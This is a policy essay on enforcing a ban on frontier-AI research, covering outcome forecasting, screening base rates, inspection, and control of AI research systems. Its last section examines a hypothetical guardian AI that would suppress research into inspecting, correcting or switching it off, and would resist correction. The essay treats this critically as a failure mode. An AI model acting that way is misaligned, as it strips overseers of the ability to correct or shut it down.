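Classifying a plan means forecasting its results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and AI can do this. The test used pairs of methods from published AI papers, with the results removed from the descriptions, and asked which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to search earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

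Human experts didn't do well either. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the system. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached only 60%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with a day, but a regulator with thousands of plans could not spend that long on each.

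Published papers may also be an easy test, because researchers tend to publish when their own method wins. Wen and colleagues checked that their system wasn't simply choosing the newer idea, then tried it on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill at judging new work.

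Training on past results seems to matter more than general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. A regulator could therefore build a forecaster cheaply, but under a ban the forecaster would have fewer and fewer new results to learn from.

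Picking the better of two methods is easier than the regulator's job, which is to judge how large an effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models to predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to programs for old data-science competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the actual changes.

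All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This is a serious flaw for a regulator, which would use the forecasts to find the rare changes with large effects. The strongest models also seemed to do somewhat worse when given only a description of the idea without the code, and there usually isn't any code when a project is registered.

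Even imperfect forecasts could help a regulator, who could approve the first fifth of a large training run and decide about the rest after seeing the early results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first fifth of a run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. For a smoothly falling loss, the best models cut the error by about two thirds compared with assuming that the last value would continue. They did worse on reinforcement learning, and no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

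Forecasts for upstream fields appear less accurate. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that leading models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14% to 26% accuracy, and that experts' accuracy was about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with results on pairs, where guessing gives 50%, but they give little reason to expect that an official could read a neuroscience proposal and foresee its use in AI ten years later.

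The forecasts are improving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows, and on the current trend future models would close 90% of it by late 2030. But none of these studies examines whether a method invented for one purpose would make general-purpose models cheaper to train. For now, forecasting seems good enough to choose which plans an official should read first, but much too poor to be the basis for forbidding particular plans.

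A good forecaster would also help a secret laboratory, which could use it to learn which methods will work and skip the failures. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to guide automated research. The regulator would therefore have to guard its forecaster closely, which would make it harder to give researchers full reasons for a ruling.

### What a screen does to 100,000 papers

Even an accurate screening program can flag many harmless papers when restricted research is rare. Suppose researchers write 100,000 machine learning papers a year, 500 of which contain restricted research, and a program classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 475 of the restricted papers and 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of the 5,450 flagged papers would be restricted.

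The assumed volume is too low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, of which its software labelled about 196,000 as machine learning. Submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The table shows how the result changes with volume and with two improvements to the screen. Every row assumes 500 restricted papers and 95% accuracy.

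| What the regulator screens | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right | Restricted papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 papers | 475 | 4,975 | 8.7% | 25 |
| 196,000 papers | 475 | 9,775 | 4.6% | 25 |
| 100,000 papers, then a second independent check of those flagged | 451 | 249 | 64% | 49 |
| Only 5,000 papers from high-risk groups, containing 400 of the 500 | 380 | 230 | 62% | 120 |

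A second check helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on the same papers probably wouldn't. Screening only high-risk groups costs far less than screening everyone and leaves most researchers alone, though it misses every restricted paper from other groups. It still seems the better choice for a ban that only needs to slow progress.

An accuracy of 95% is also generous. If the screen were right 77% of the time, the rate Wen and colleagues reached on their easier task, it would flag 22,885 harmless papers to find 385 restricted ones. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which concerns AI-written text in academic publishing, treats a flag as an allegation and recommends that anyone testing a detector state how common they assume violations to be. A research regulator should also publish the rate of violations it assumes.

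NeurIPS has tried a similar screen for a different offence. In 2026, its position paper track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers ran 969 submissions through a commercial detector, rejected 178 and, for another 123, gave authors a chance to prove that they had complied, for example with a version history of the paper. The result depended heavily on the length of the text blocks that the detector examined (NeurIPS, 2026). With blocks of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90 out of 100 for AI use, compared with 12.7% when the blocks were about 100 words long.

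The organisers chose the more lenient setting, and audits had put the detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At that rate, screening the 100,000 papers would wrongly flag only about 100. Such detectors can be trained on any number of human and AI texts, but nobody has a large collection of papers labelled by whether they brought AGI closer. The organisers also put the burden of proof on the authors, which a conference can do because the worst penalty is a rejected paper. A regulator that can send people to prison should carry that burden itself.

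### What inspectors can and cannot see

A screen works only on research that people submit. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with a research ban one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. His 2026 paper reviews 28 ways to check compliance but takes no position on which research a ban should cover. Its findings still matter to that decision, because a rule that nobody can check mostly restrains people who would have obeyed anyway.

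Small experiments are the hardest to find. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. A government therefore has to rely on people for information about work on this scale. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

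Whistleblowers look especially useful, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding them. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Article IX goes further and suggests monitoring the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related areas. That could include the weather researcher, who has broken no law. Paying informants seems much easier to justify than monitoring her.

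Tests at scale are easier to see, and Scher's most promising suggestion for them is to review the code of large training runs. Anyone who wanted to use a monitored cluster would submit their code, and inspectors, probably with the help of software, would confirm that each method was either public before the ban or irrelevant to frontier AI. A team could invent a better optimizer on eight hidden chips, but it could not use the optimizer on any cluster large enough to train a frontier model without showing it to an inspector.

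This review enforces a narrow rule at the point of use. It avoids most of the forecasting problem because inspectors only have to check whether the code contains something new, not predict what an idea will lead to. The review would not catch secret data centers, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It also works less well for data than for algorithms. Inspectors can read a new training algorithm in a few pages of code, but a better selection of text is spread over trillions of words, and Scher finds that the methods for verifying training data are not ready. He suggests cruder rules, such as a limit on the share of AI-generated text.

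Most people would probably stop without having to be caught. Scher guesses that once the research was illegal, total effort on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a compute cap would stay effective for 10 to 100 times as long. Progress would probably fall by less, because the people who carried on would drop their weaker ideas first. AI systems could also replace some of the missing effort.

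The model clause can therefore keep its current boundary, but enforcement needs to vary within it. Inspectors can directly check new methods in large runs, while the law depends on deterrence and informants for small experiments on general-purpose models. Extending the clause to statistics or neuroscience would add an enormous number of small projects that inspectors couldn't see, and would cover only a few more restricted results, which they might not recognise.

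### When AI does the research

This assumes that people do most of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI can choose and interpret experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts. Each expert or AI model described experiments, and the same AI programmer ran them all on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The researchers then compared how much chip time a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

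The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The result may not carry over to frontier research, which often lacks the quick, reliable score that these problems came with. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, its efficiency fell by about half, though they had too few tasks to be sure of the drop. They also examined 540 of the models' final solutions and found no component new to the literature. The models mostly tuned and combined published methods, as did the human experts.

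That last finding is worrying for a ban because the model clause is meant to stop people from adapting published methods, and AI can now do this on one chip. Forty hours on an H100 is at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one-seventieth of MIRI's threshold for monitoring. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could run about 3,500 such projects a year. Each project would produce no conference paper to review and might involve only one person to interview.

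Control would then have to shift from fields of research to the AI systems that do it. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, but that watching them closely raises fewer moral and legal objections. He considers three kinds of control:

- preventing developers from training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data
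- keeping such models from spreading, which requires better security at AI companies
- checking what people ask the models to do, and blocking requests for restricted research

The limit on code would make a model much less useful to ordinary programmers, and it would not affect models that already exist. Checking requests is more practical for companies that run their models on large, known clusters, since many of them already scan for other forbidden uses. These checks would not cover a capable model running on a hidden cluster.

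The checks would also need a definition of restricted research, so they would raise the same classification problem on a much larger scale. If a company handled a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about a million false alarms a day, more than any appeals body could hear. The filter would probably have to look for long, organised projects instead of single questions.

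Several proposals from 2026 already focus on controlling AI systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given level of capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

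None of the three defines its target by academic field, and none would forbid mathematicians from publishing. They are also much weaker than a ban. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But a government that wanted a ban could use the same distinction, putting its strictest controls on AI systems that do research and lighter ones on human researchers.

The case for doing so depends on how much AI already contributes. IFP found limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress overall, and noted that independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. In November, Cotra (2026) drew on an investigation by METR to conclude in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI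 contributed much. If Cotra is right, a ban that restrained only human researchers would already miss much of the work.

### Why the list of restricted methods would grow

The model clause lets the regulator revise its list of restricted methods, and the regulator would have an incentive to add more methods than it removed. Officials would take the blame for clearing a method that later helped someone build a dangerous system, but not for blocking one that would have improved storm warnings, because nobody would know what had been lost.

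Suppose a method has a probability p of being dangerous. Clearing a dangerous method costs society L, and blocking a harmless one costs c. Blocking it is worthwhile if

p > c / (c + L)

If the harm from a leak (L) is 100 times the harm from a wrongful refusal (c), society should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if officials take the full blame for a leak and feel only a tenth of the harm from a wrongful refusal, their own threshold is about 0.1%. In the earlier example, 0.5% of papers were restricted, which falls between the two thresholds. An official who knew nothing about a paper would therefore block it, even though she should clear it by society's standard.

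A supporter of the ban might reply that L is human extinction, so the threshold should be close to zero anyway. This would be a good argument if each leaked method led to superintelligence, but most would only shorten the time that a compute cap remains effective, and a regulator can partly make up for that by lowering the cap.

Benson-Tilsen expected the opposite pressure and worried that the treaty's committee would be too lenient. The list might loosen for the work that matters most and tighten for everyone else, because AI companies can afford lobbyists and lawyers and university statisticians mostly can't. Scher also warns that governments could use the verification system for political repression, and IFP says any policy in this area must not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

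A sunset date would remove each method from the list after, say, three years unless the regulator showed that it was still dangerous. Experience with the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 suggests that this isn't enough by itself. Under the act, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. In peacetime the order lapses after a year unless an agency renews it, but agencies renew so many that more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time in recent years. Renewing a method's listing should require new evidence, and somebody other than the regulator should judge it.

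Outside reviewers could also measure how often the regulator wrongly blocks a method, since these mistakes, unlike leaks, come to light only if someone looks for them. They could draw 200 blocked methods at random each year and test them on language models in a secure facility. If 120 saved no compute, the legislature would learn that about 60% of the regulator's refusals were wrong. Sampling approvals would reveal much less. In the earlier example, the screen missed 25 restricted papers among the 94,550 it cleared, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

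Compensation would make the regulator pay for those refusals. The Invention Secrecy Act lets inventors claim it, and a research law could repay teams for work that officials cleared at registration but later barred them from publishing. If the regulator wrongly blocked all 4,975 harmless papers in the example and had to pay each team $200,000, it would owe about $1 billion. The payments should cover only money already spent, or people would design projects in the hope of a refusal. Of the three remedies, compensation seems most likely to change daily decisions, because it comes out of the regulator's own budget.

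### A guardian AI with the same job

Some people would give the whole task to a machine. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance network and an army of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology until humanity understood how to create a superintelligence safely, and it would hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel wanted it to have a strong inhibition against acts that most people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

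A common criticism is that making a machine safe enough for this job would require solving most of the alignment problem, and anyone who had done that would have much less need of a guardian. Building such a machine would also break the laws discussed here. The American bill, for instance, would cover any system at or above human level, whatever its purpose.

A guardian would also have the regulator's bias in an extreme form. If its only goal is to prevent rivals, it loses nothing by blocking harmless research, so c is zero and so is its threshold. It would forbid any project with the slightest chance of helping a rival, including nearly all of computer science, much of mathematics and neuroscience, and perhaps teaching children to program. Human officials would run out of staff or exhaust the public's patience long before they banned that much.

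The study of the guardian itself might be the science most at risk. Research on how to inspect, correct or switch off a powerful AI could help people replace the guardian, so it threatens the guardian's ability to do its job. Goertzel's rule about threatening technologies would give the guardian a reason to stop this research. But the same alignment research would have to succeed before anyone could safely end the arrangement.

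The inhibition against unpopular acts offers only partial protection, because most people have never heard of most research fields and might not object to losing one. A legislature can repeal a bad entry on a human regulator's list, but the guardian's decisions would stand unless its builders had made it accept correction.

The guardian's designers could give it a narrower task. Only people could write or change the list of forbidden acts, and the guardian would intervene only when somebody was about to train or run a forbidden system. If it could reliably detect every large training run, there would be little reason to restrict research at all, because it could step in just before the run began. Human inspectors need a research ban partly because they can't detect training runs that reliably. But such monitoring doesn't obviously require a superhuman AI with an army of robots, and a government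 could improve its monitoring without building one.
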